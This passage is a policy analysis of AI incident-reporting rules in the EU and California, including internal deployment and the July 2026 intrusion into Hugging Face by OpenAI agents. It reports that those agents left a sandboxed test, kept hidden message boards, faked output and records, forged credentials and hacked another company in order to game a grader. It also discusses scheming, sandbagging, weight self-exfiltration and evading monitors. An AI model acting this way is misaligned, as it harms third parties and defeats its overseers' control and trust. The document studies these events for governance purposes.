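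The definition of "serious incident" was also never adapted to general-purpose models, a problem that LawAI, a legal research institute, traces in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* to how legislators wrote the Act. The Act treats a model as a component, essentially a set of weights, and a system as the working product built around it. Legislators originally aimed the Act at systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added a section on general-purpose models, which borrowed the term "serious incident."

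The mismatch matters most for cyberattacks and stolen weights. Suppose a model breaks into another company's network and copies its files. Nobody is hurt, and the network probably isn't critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property, but LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which copying files doesn't damage. The theft of a model's weights fits even less well, since the thief may take them from a storage server without any AI system malfunctioning. Read literally, the Act has much the same gap on stolen weights as California's law.

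The Commission has tried to close this gap through its guidelines. According to LawAI, the guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and their examples include cyberattacks and the copying of weights out of a secure environment, including by the model itself. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

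It is uncertain how a court would rule, and both sides have reasonable arguments. LawAI supports the Commission's reading because EU courts consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, and incident reports exist so that regulators learn about systemic risks they would otherwise miss. A company facing a fine could argue that the legislators listed four results, not including cybersecurity breaches, and that a regulator shouldn't be able to add a fifth through guidelines. The Commission's reading is better policy, but writing it into the Act would be much safer.

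Even on that reading, companies have to decide when a breach is "serious" and whether a breach "related to the model" includes an attack by the model on someone else. LawAI argues that such attacks count, partly because the examples include a model copying its own weights, which makes the model the actor as well as the target. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that September for high-risk AI systems, but it leaves out general-purpose models.

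### The Code's deadlines

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines that depend on what happened. Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
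| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, possibly because an attack may still be spreading, so a regulator can do more with a quick warning. A signatory has five days to report a serious theft of model weights whether or not anyone is hurt, while a company in California or New York has no duty to report the theft until it leads to death or injury.

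The first report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days that analyzes the causes, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. California's law requires a short description and makes later amendments optional. If companies file them, the EU's reports should therefore be far more useful for working out what went wrong.

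The Code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The Code's provision is weaker than a safe harbor because the Commission can still penalize violations that the report reveals.

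### Near misses

The Code doesn't require companies to report near misses, so it sets no deadline for doing so. But companies must take near misses into account when they identify risks. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must review its safety framework. If the company has good reason to think the near miss has seriously weakened its case for releasing the model, it must also update the model report. Incident reports can include data on near misses, but companies file these reports only after a serious incident.

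The AI Office could therefore learn of a near miss through an updated model report, which the company must send within five business days of confirming the update. This route is slow and uncertain because the company decides whether its case for release still holds, and the Code sets no deadline for finishing the update beyond a "reasonable amount of time". A model still in development may not have a model report to update.

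Companies must also consider near misses involving "similar" models, which would include competitors' models. But competitors don't have to tell anyone about their near misses, so companies can usually consider only the ones that become public.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that lists gaps including the lack of a duty to report near misses and of any way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. They found similar gaps across the countries they studied. They also found that only the EU, of the twenty jurisdictions, imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, which makes the lack of a near-miss duty there more surprising.

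### The Digital Omnibus and the Commission's new powers

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on July 27. It did not change the definition of a serious incident, the two-week notice, or the duty on developers of general-purpose models to report incidents.

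The law did change where some other reports go. A company that builds a high-risk AI system, such as a hiring tool, on its own model must now report serious incidents involving that system to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. This could help the AI Office connect a problem in a product with the underlying model. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for hiring tools and similar uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Few reports are likely to take this route before then.

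Another amendment ended the Commission's power to give a code of practice legal force across the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The preamble to the Omnibus says the codes have "limited legal effect." The 2-, 5-, 10- and 15-day deadlines are promises by the companies that signed, so a company that hasn't signed can argue that 20 days is fast enough.

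On August 2, 2026, a few days after the Omnibus took effect, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also lets it fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

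The power to demand information may matter more for early warning than the fines. Signatories must track information about events that could lead to a serious incident, because the evidence may be gone by the time they learn of one, and must keep the records for at least five years. The records normally stay with the company. Since August, the Commission has been able to ask for them before anyone is hurt, but to do so it must already know of something worth asking about.

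### Models that never leave the company

The least settled question about the EU's rules is whether any of these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The straightforward argument that they don't is based on the Act's wording, which covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union," as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business, and a company that uses a model only internally hasn't done that.

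The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also exempts research by excluding models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, reads this together with a similar exemption elsewhere in the Act and concludes that only models on the EU market are covered. An AI company's staff use internal models mainly to write code and run experiments, so the company could claim the exemption by describing nearly everything those models do as research and development.

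Several provisions suggest that the Act also covers models before release. *Article 55* requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The two-week notice can fall due before training has finished, which would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models. LawAI reports that, according to some scholars, a developer planning an EU release has to follow the rules throughout development, but the Commission can enforce them only after the launch. That is probably the best reading, though it means that a company that decides not to release a model would never face enforcement over it.

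The strongest argument for covering a model that is never released comes from recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses. Under the recital, a model counts as on the market when the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include a company's own use of it in the EU. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If engineers in a developer's Paris office use an unreleased frontier model every day, the Commission could argue that the Act already covers it.

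The research exemption might still prevail over this argument, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The argument also depends on the model being used in the EU, which it is not if only staff in San Francisco have access to it. The models that companies keep internal may also be their most capable, so the law's coverage is uncertain for the models about which early information would be most valuable.

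When an incident involves both a released model and an internal one, LawAI argues that the released model brings the whole event under the Act, and that a report leaving out the internal model would omit relevant information. It thinks this is the most natural basis for the notice OpenAI gave the AI Office about its agents' intrusion in July 2026. But the argument doesn't apply when every model involved is internal.

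### Alder under the EU's rules

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has signed the Code and plans to release its model in the EU in April, and the hospital is also in the EU. If Alder knew by July 1 of the previous year that its training run would pass 10^25 operations, the Commission would have received Alder's notice by July 15, almost six months before the hacking test on January 12. The notice would not have covered hacking. Alder might have forecast a model with that ability in its framework, but it could wait until the model report in April to disclose the test result.

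The contained breakout on February 3 wouldn't require an incident report, because the model's weights never left the company and nothing outside it was damaged. Alder might have to review its framework and send the AI Office any changes, but it could conclude that a patch had solved the problem.

The intrusion on February 20 would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would be due by February 25, twelve days before the patient's injury and almost four weeks before Alder's report would be due in California. If Alder rejected the Commission's reading of the Act and had not signed the Code, it might report nothing until the injury on March 9. And if it had never intended to release the model, it could argue that it didn't have to report the injury either.

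On the most favorable assumptions, the Commission would know about Alder's model for seven months before it received an incident report, which it would receive only after the model had broken into another company.

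## 2024 to mid-2026: why duties tied to release miss the most capable models

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a report due at release may reach a government months after the company's staff started working with the model. In October 2024, a few weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed earlier disclosure. They had disagreed about the bill but agreed that outsiders knew too little about what the companies were building. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published their proposal as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

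The first proposed measure was a capability trigger. A company would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a "novel and major capability," as defined in the company's own safety plan. It would have to disclose only that the model had the capability, not how the company achieved it. The company could also disclose this through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the company's name.

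Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, along with redacted "safety cases," or arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The safety cases would also cover models the company hadn't released. No regulator would have to approve them, but outside scientists could look for mistakes. Kokotajlo and Ball also proposed whistleblower protections much like SB 1047's.

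Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public to have early information, because they feared that companies could build systems of "world-changing capability" with only their own staff and perhaps a few senior officials knowing. Most later schemes send this information to an agency in confidence, which would do little to address that fear.

Anonymity would probably protect companies less than the proposal suggests. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so competitors could often guess which one had made the disclosure, and even from an anonymous notice they would learn that the ability was achievable. The trigger also works only if the company has listed the ability as major and tests for it. A California Assembly committee added a similar trigger, with the same weakness, to SB 53 in July 2025, but it was no longer in the bill by September.

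### What companies do with unreleased models

The case for treating internal use separately comes largely from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The study defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Such a system may have fewer safeguards than the public version and much more access. For example, an internal model may be able to read confidential code, change experimental code and launch training runs, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, even ones the public version would refuse.

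Companies have a strong commercial reason to work this way, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive employees. A model that does some of the researchers' work helps the company build a better model, which can then do more of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By January 2026, according to Kwon and Casper, he had reported that AI was writing about that share of Anthropic's internal code.

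Stix and colleagues expected that companies would also release less, since selling a model that speeds up research would help their competitors. The evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the internal period seems to have shortened since. The guide gives three weeks for GPT-5, but that is only how long an outside evaluator had access before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer.

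The Apollo study focuses on two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly give research work to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and the model could use that work to gain access and computing power. The other is that AI might improve AI so quickly inside one company that the company gained enormous power before governments noticed. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their internal models. This makes it hard to estimate how likely either danger is, but it is also a good reason to require more information from companies.

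### Pesticides, toxins and experimental aircraft

Governments already oversee many dangerous things before anyone can buy them. Stix and colleagues looked at the rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, nuclear reactor research, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices. They gave most weight to toxins, chemicals and pesticides because these can cause harm that spreads quickly and widely and can't be reversed, which they fear AI could also do. In these industries, they often found requirements to assess risks, share safety information with selected parties, and limit who inside an organization may handle the dangerous material.

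Kwon and Casper also compare frontier AI with nuclear power and drug development. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing. Frontier AI companies have to disclose very little at the equivalent stage.

These examples show that oversight before sale has precedents, but they are less helpful on how to do it. A pesticide has a fixed formula, so a test from January still applies in March. An internal AI model may change in that time, because no customers need a stable version and the company can keep training it and connecting it to new tools. An agency that copied the pesticide rules might therefore receive a study of a model that is no longer in use. There is also no agreed AI equivalent of a toxicity test.

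Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card (a document describing a model's abilities, test results and safeguards) before deploying the model internally, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They also recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use the model, setting up an internal oversight board and making emergency plans jointly with governments. They address these recommendations to companies, and suggest that a government could offer help with energy and security in return for the information.

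They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. A few months later, California ruled out that reading in SB 53. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and covers internal use in separate provisions.

### Arguments about using release as the trigger

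Companies were already writing system cards for new models before any law required it, so release was a convenient time for a legal duty to apply. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a system card at deployment and update it after any substantial revision. SB 53 requires a public report before or at deployment, which can be the company's system card. The EU's model report is also normally due by release.

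Someone can steal a model's weights, or the model can sabotage the company's research, while the model is still internal. A report at release would then describe the danger only after it had led to harm. If the company never releases the model, there may be no report at all.

Release is also a bad time to require careful work, because companies launch models in a hurry and staff are under pressure to rush anything due before launch. Safety staff might write a better report if it were due a month after release, or every quarter.

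A duty tied to release could encourage secrecy, because a company can avoid the duty by keeping the model internal. This effect is probably small, since a system card costs little compared with the revenue from a new model. It would grow if the law required something expensive at release, such as a long outside audit, or if a company already preferred to keep its best research model away from competitors.

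The most serious problem arises if internal models get far ahead of public ones. An official could then read every system card and still badly underestimate what the companies can do, because each card would describe a model its developer had already surpassed. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if companies become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research.

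The best reply to this is that anyone can see a release. Users, journalists, academics and competitors all notice a new model, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a company that failed to publish its system card would quickly be caught. Internal use doesn't alert outsiders in this way. A regulator can't enforce a deadline that starts when staff begin using a model if only the company knows when that was, or even that the model exists.

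The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the government ask developers for code, training data and weights whether or not they had released anything. But officials would have to know which companies to ask, and Kwon and Casper found that the bill's enforcement would apply only to released systems.

Internal milestones are also hard to define. A company may train dozens of short-lived variants, and requiring a report before each one would create a lot of paperwork and the same rushed work that critics expect at launches. Companies would, with some reason, resist describing unannounced products, because a leak could help a competitor. Release also changes the risk, because it increases the number of people who can misuse the model from a few thousand employees to millions.

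Defenders of release-based reports can argue that the last released model is a reasonable guide to the next one. This is true if progress is gradual and companies build safeguards with enough margin to protect against the model in training as well, but not if that model is suddenly much better at something dangerous.

It is probably best to keep the public report at release, when outsiders can check that it was published, and add regular confidential reports on internal models. A company would also file an extra confidential report after a large jump in ability. The regular reports don't depend on defining a milestone, and a company can't avoid them by postponing a launch. Officials would still have to trust the company about which models it was using internally.

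### What California requires

SB 53 already has part of this arrangement. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights and how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally." The Act does not define "extensively," so a company could reasonably disagree with the state about whether 50 engineers using a model every day counts.

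Section 22757.12(d) requires a company to send the Office of Emergency Services a "summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule." New York's amended law contains substantially the same duty, according to Delaney and colleagues.

Several words in this provision are weak:

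- **"Summary."** The office has no right under this provision to the test results themselves. A company could run 40 tests and send two pages saying that the risk was low. Kwon and Casper note that the Act has no independent way of checking such a statement.
- **"Any assessment."** The duty covers assessments the company has made, whatever they concluded. If it made none, it has nothing to summarize.
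- **"Reasonable schedule."** The Act doesn't give a maximum interval or specify who decides what is reasonable. It mentions "written updates, as appropriate," but these could be updates to the schedule rather than to the summaries.

The framework partly offsets the second weakness. The law doesn't set a standard for the framework, but a company must follow the one it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that had promised to assess every new model before internal use would break the law by skipping an assessment. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a summary that hid an alarming result could be illegal. But the company chooses what to promise, and the state would need to find out about the hidden result, most likely from an employee.

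In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. For internal models, the law relies much more on trust than on verification, because California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the company's private assessment and can't test the model itself.

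The public knows very little about how the duty is working. Companies file through a portal run by Cal OES's cybersecurity center. The office's page describing the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not give the number of filings or name the companies that made them. The law does not require the office to publish either, since the office's annual report from 2027 will cover only critical safety incidents. Within the office, only staff with a "specific need to know" may see reports on internal use.

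The secrecy may also limit what other governments learn. One provision expressly lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention the internal-use summaries, according to AGORA. The office might still be able to share a summary with an official who needed it, but the Act would have been clearer if the provision had included them. As it stands, if a summary warned that an unreleased model could break into government networks, the office might have no obvious way to send it to the people who defend those networks.

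### What a good report would contain

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to fill in what the California, New York and EU rules leave open. They wanted one format that a company could use for all three. The guide goes beyond the legal minimum, and no company has to follow it.

The guide covers two "threat vectors," or ways an internal model could lead to disaster. The model might misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with it. Either the model or the person could sabotage the company's research, carry out something like a cyberattack, or copy the weights out of the company. For each threat vector, the report should consider means, motive and opportunity.

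| | The model misbehaves | An insider misuses or steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Skill at coding, hacking and AI research; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more help it gives with weapons or hacking than public models do |
| **Motive** | What it does when it seems to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; misconduct in daily use | Background checks; broken security rules; number of staff flagged as a concern |
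| **Opportunity** | What it can access and change; how well monitoring catches deliberate attempts to evade it | Who can use it or reach its weights; logging; actions that need a second person's approval |

The company should use this evidence to argue that using the model internally is acceptably safe. An argument that the model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. An argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on the company's controls, so the company should test them by having people or models attack them. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable model with wide access to the company's systems will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, since models sometimes fake good behavior in tests.

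A company has some chance of noticing this if the model reasons in readable text. The guide therefore includes questions about how much of the reasoning people can read and whether training has made it less reliable. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that competition may push developers toward more efficient designs with no readable reasoning.

The guide suggests concrete ways to measure how far AI has taken over AI research. A company could report what share of its real software tasks the model can complete, or how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. It could also compare its spending on running research models with its researchers' salaries. Receiving these figures every quarter would give a government an early sign that progress was speeding up, even if no model had crossed a danger threshold.

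The item most relevant to incident reporting covers misconduct in daily use. Delaney and colleagues want companies to include any concerning model behavior, such as attempting something unauthorized, even if it did no damage. They say the bar should be "deliberately low," because the purpose is to find warning signs. The state would then learn of near misses through the quarterly summary, although California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of them. A company could do this now without a change in the law.

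The guide proposes that a company report every three months, and also within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident invalidates its previous safety argument. Small changes, such as giving a model one new tool, could wait for the quarterly report. Reports should include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Details of defenses against insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them.

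The guide judges an internal model by how much risk it adds to what public models already pose. This is questionable because public models keep getting more capable too, so a company could truthfully report a small increase every quarter while the total risk became very large. The approach makes sense for a single report and spares companies from having to prove that a model is perfectly safe, but reports should also give the absolute level of risk.

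### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a new level of hacking ability, is a good test of these rules because the dates are public. Delaney and colleagues report that an early version was available inside the company from February 24, 2026. Anthropic first ran a 24-hour review, which included checking whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

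Anthropic announced the model on April 7, exactly six weeks later, and gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners through its Project Glasswing program. Anthropic did not plan a general release. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and the company thought wide access would help attackers.

For six weeks, as far as the public record shows, only people at Anthropic knew what the model could do. The company may have briefed officials privately, but Delaney and colleagues don't mention any briefings. SB 53 had been in force since January 1. The table shows when different rules would have produced information, assuming the model exceeded California's computing threshold.

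| Rule | Information due |
|---|---|
| IAPS guide: within 14 days of a much riskier model entering internal use | March 10 |
| SB 53: confidential summary for the first quarter | March 31, if Anthropic filed by calendar quarter and had assessed the model's internal use by then |
| SB 53: public report when a third party gets the model to use | About April 7 |
| A rule that applied only to general release | Never, for this model |

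California's definition of "deploy" worked well in this case. The partners wanted the model to secure their own software, so giving it to them counted as deployment even though the public couldn't use it. It would not have counted if they had only been evaluating the model for Anthropic, so a company that wanted to postpone its public report could try to describe its first partners as testers.

The quarterly summary might have reached the state only a week before the announcement, and it might have contained very little. A company on a different schedule could have filed in mid-February, before staff had the model, and not again until May. Kokotajlo and Ball's trigger could have produced a notice earlier than any rule in the table, but only if Anthropic's safety plan had listed this level of hacking as a major capability.

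After April 7, outsiders knew a good deal about the model, but most could not try it and had to rely on Anthropic and its partners. Delaney and colleagues describe it as a new class of model. If that is right, it counts against the argument that the last released model is a good guide to the next.

The case also shows why a confidential summary can't replace a public document. In April Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained Mythos Preview in a way that could make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior, and that it was unsure how much this had affected the final model. Two researchers, Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that this had happened more than once and argued that the company's processes were inadequate. They could make that argument because Anthropic had published the details, which an official with only a two-page summary might never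 have known to ask for.

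## Summer 2026: intrusions by AI agents that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools. Most of these agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no government would have learned about it through a duty tied to release. According to the state office that receives incident reports, California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion either.

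### From a hacking test to a real break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox, without open internet access or any approved way to contact the others. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and some may have been impossible.

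OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning signs to May, when the company was still training the internal model and others like it. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents on an internal system, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the people leading the response didn't know that agents were using the system as a message board. They repaired the system, which incidentally erased the board, and the hacking tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board and reached the internet again.

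Agents that were stuck on their tasks then searched outside services for the answers. On July 10, one of them found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over the following weekend, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and more credentials. The cheating was mostly pointless, because most of the agents already had the right code and were wrong to expect the grader to check how they had found it.

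Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring and stopped it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company's log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.

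OpenAI didn't know either. Its agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own network, where a security alert on July 19 led staff to investigate. They made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI (2026) published a statement on July 21. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

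### An outside investigation with agreed limits

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The unreleased model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9, for roughly 5 percent.

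The researchers took no payment, but they agreed not to address several questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the warnings in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when."

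OpenAI has partly answered that question by admitting that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The researchers did not check that account. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which is not limited to the topics OpenAI chose.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

Two California Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing for August 10, titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). By that date, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions by their own models. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that these cases were different because "there was no attacker." No human had directed the intrusions. He also said that the state knew about them from voluntary public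 disclosures, not from any legal duty to report, according to CalMatters' transcript.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, but he didn't say whether the portal had received anything. Since the intrusions, his staff had been briefing developers on what the law required.

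A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident involving them. That limit is reasonable, since the state has no use for a report every time a criminal sends a phishing email to someone at OpenAI. But in this case the AI was the intruder, and Snow himself had told legislators that this was new.

Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She described its threshold as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but that threshold applies to only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. In their exchange, neither she nor Snow mentioned deception, the only kind that requires no harm.

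| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Facts of the Hugging Face case | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights, causing death or injury | No known theft of weights; no known injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, which is on the law's list, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | A clear loss of control in the ordinary sense; no known injury | No |
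| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Faked records and hidden communication during a hacking test | Arguable |

The third row shows how much the wording changed in 2025. The July 8 draft of SB 53 covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and hire forensic specialists, so OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that the draft did not apply.

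Other US laws don't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella explain that state breach-notification laws apply when certain personal information leaks, but a model can break into a company without accessing any. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case under the federal anti-hacking statute but would face hard questions about intent, since no person chose the target. Even a successful prosecution would come long after the intrusion.

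### Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?

The law's exclusion for evaluations appears in only one of the four parts, the one on deception. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it removes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

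ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI asked its agents to attack the programs it had assigned them, but it did not ask them to fake their records or plot with one another. The exclusion makes sense for a test that tempts a model to lie, because the state would learn little from a report that the model lied. It would learn much more from a report that a model started deceiving its developer during a test of something else, and the wording leaves that reportable.

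The exclusion is probably meant for cases like one in April, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system and sent a message because a researcher had asked it to try. Anthropic could reasonably say that the test had elicited the escape. But KQED reports that the model went further than the challenge required, and the exclusion might not cover the extra steps.

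OpenAI's best argument for applying the exclusion would be that a hacking test invites a model to subvert controls, and that nobody can clearly separate the controls it was supposed to attack from the ones it wasn't. This argument is weak because the company had built the sandbox to make that separation. It also doesn't apply to the message boards and internet access in May and June, which began in training runs.

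Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, three other conditions must be met. The first is that the model must count as a frontier model. LawAI notes that public data doesn't show whether the internal model used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't establish whether it passed this threshold.

The Act also requires deception "against the frontier developer." More than 7 percent of the transcripts that Greenblatt and his colleagues studied contained output that agents had deliberately faked, and agents also tried to edit the records of what they had done. But the fakes were easy-to-notice trials, and the researchers did not see any agent succeed in altering the original transcripts. The agents mostly tried to fool the automatic grader and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A lawyer for OpenAI would stress that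 finding. A lawyer for the state could answer that the grader and the logs belong to OpenAI, and that the Act refers to deceptive techniques, which don't require a human victim. The state's lawyer could add that agents later forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI's network, which looks like a deceptive way to get past a control, whatever the motive.

The claim is most likely to fail on the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents." These statements suggest that the company has raised its estimate of the risk. It could still argue that the incident revealed an existing risk, or that the increase came from the models' hacking skill and not from the deception. The Act gives no baseline for choosing between these readings.

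So Snow's conclusion is defensible but not obvious, and he gave the legislators no reasons for it. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, wouldn't offer a legal classification while the company was still investigating. A cautious company might have filed an incident report anyway, since these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### How much a report would have helped

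If the deception part did apply, and the 15 days started when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on July 20, the report was due on August 4. By then OpenAI had published more on its website than the report would have had to contain. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

She is right about the July intrusion, for which a lower reporting threshold would have added little. But a law that required companies to report any agent that got around the controls on its internet access would have covered the May events. If the internal team's observations in late May counted as discovery, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

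That assumes the right people at OpenAI would have recognized a reportable event, and the July 5 response suggests they might not have. The team that saw the behavior and the leaders who handled the outage had different information. A legal deadline might have forced them to share what they knew, since someone would have had to be responsible for filing, but it might equally have passed without anyone noticing.

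Better monitoring would have given less warning but may have been more likely to work. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

### The European answer

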